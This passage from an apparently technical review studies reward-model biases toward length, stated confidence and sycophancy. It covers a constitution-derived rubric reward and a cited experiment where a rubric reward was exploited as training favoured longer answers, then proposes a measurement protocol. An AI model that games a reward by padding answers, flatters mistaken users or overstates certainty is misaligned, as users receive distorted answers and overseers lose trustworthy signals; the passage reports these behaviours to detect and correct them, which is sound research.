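This can also remove useful information. If longer answers are often better because they are more complete, a reward model that can't represent length may judge completeness less well. The same problem arises with agreement when the user is right. Expressed confidence is not among the three biases, and because DIR retrains the reward model, the new model could give confidence more weight as a stand-in for the attributes DIR suppresses. Lamparth and colleagues classify DIR as undetermined because its results don't separate the removal of bias from general improvement and don't include measurements of other biases after training.

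Another approach is to make every part of the reward visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, including one for overstating certainty, and uses 89 of them in its experiments. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The initial weights come from a regression that predicts how a model guided by the constitution ranks the answers.

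The grader scores sycophancy by comparing an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive even though the constitution discourages it, a preference that would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt. They then asked it to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models tested, including on a type of text left out of training.

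A developer sets the rubric's weights but does not directly control the resulting behaviour. If the less sycophantic candidates are longer, a sycophancy penalty will select longer answers even when every other weight stays the same. Gaebler and colleagues tested for some side effects. Changing the reward for political arguments had little effect on harmfulness, but a greater reward for helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal. Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable as the weights changed. The main results do not include length or stated confidence. Because the candidate answers were fixed in advance, a developer could compare the length and stated confidence of the selected answers at each penalty strength before any training.

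A rubric is easier to exploit when the model generates new answers during training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which about 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria. As training continued, the share of newly credited items that a stronger panel of judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A reward can therefore favour length and be exploited even when it is visible.

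Of the experiments described so far, only the GRPO run with a length penalty measured all three of length, stated confidence and sycophancy after training. It tested a simple penalty that nobody had proposed as a complete remedy. The Auditor experiments measured sycophancy and length but not confidence.

### A test protocol

The following steps would show whether a fix for one of the three behaviours changes the other two.

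1. Before training, choose the quality measures and the behaviours to watch, and decide how large a change in each would matter.
2. Preview the fix with best-of-64. Let the original and corrected reward models choose from the same answers, then compare their choices for length, hedging, agreement and quality.
3. Train several policies on each reward from the same reference policy, with the same prompts, β and number of steps. Report the standard deviation of the scores under both rewards. If it changed, add runs in which the corrected reward is rescaled to the original spread.
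4. Test all the policies, including the reference policy, with the measures in the table below.
5. If quality falls, repeat the training with the fix at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If a weaker version improves on the uncorrected policy, the fix was too strong. If none does, the fix may be removing something useful.
6. Repeat the comparison with a reference policy from another model family. If the fix was estimated from data, also estimate it from a second dataset. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, changing only the average length of the answers used for the estimate turned a success with side effects into harmful substitution.

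| Behaviour | Prompts | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | open-ended requests, and questions with a known shortest sufficient answer | tokens, and characters beyond the shortest answer |
| Confidence | factual questions without answer options | mean stated confidence, ECE, AUROC, and how often right and wrong answers contain a hedge |
| Sycophancy | mild doubt, a firm contrary opinion, and personal disputes | regressive flips beyond those in a replay without the objection, and endorsement of users who were at fault |
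| Openness to correction | valid evidence against a wrong answer | share of errors corrected |
| Quality | the same factual questions with and without options, and open-ended requests | answers right, wrong and declined, and ratings by people or a judge independent of the reward model |

Testers also need to score agreement and hedging on the same replies, because separate averages don't show how often a model agrees without hedging. Suppose a fix reduces agreement with mistaken users from 40% to 30% of replies, but the share of those agreeing replies without a hedge rises from 50% to 90%. Unhedged agreement has then risen from 20% to 27% of all replies, even though agreement overall has fallen.

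The test also needs roughly 1,500 initially correct answers from each of the two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in a regressive flip rate of about 60%. That number doesn't account for variation between training runs, which adding more questions can't reduce. In the length-penalty experiment, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 23 points wide with four runs at the highest penalty. Halving that width would take about sixteen runs.
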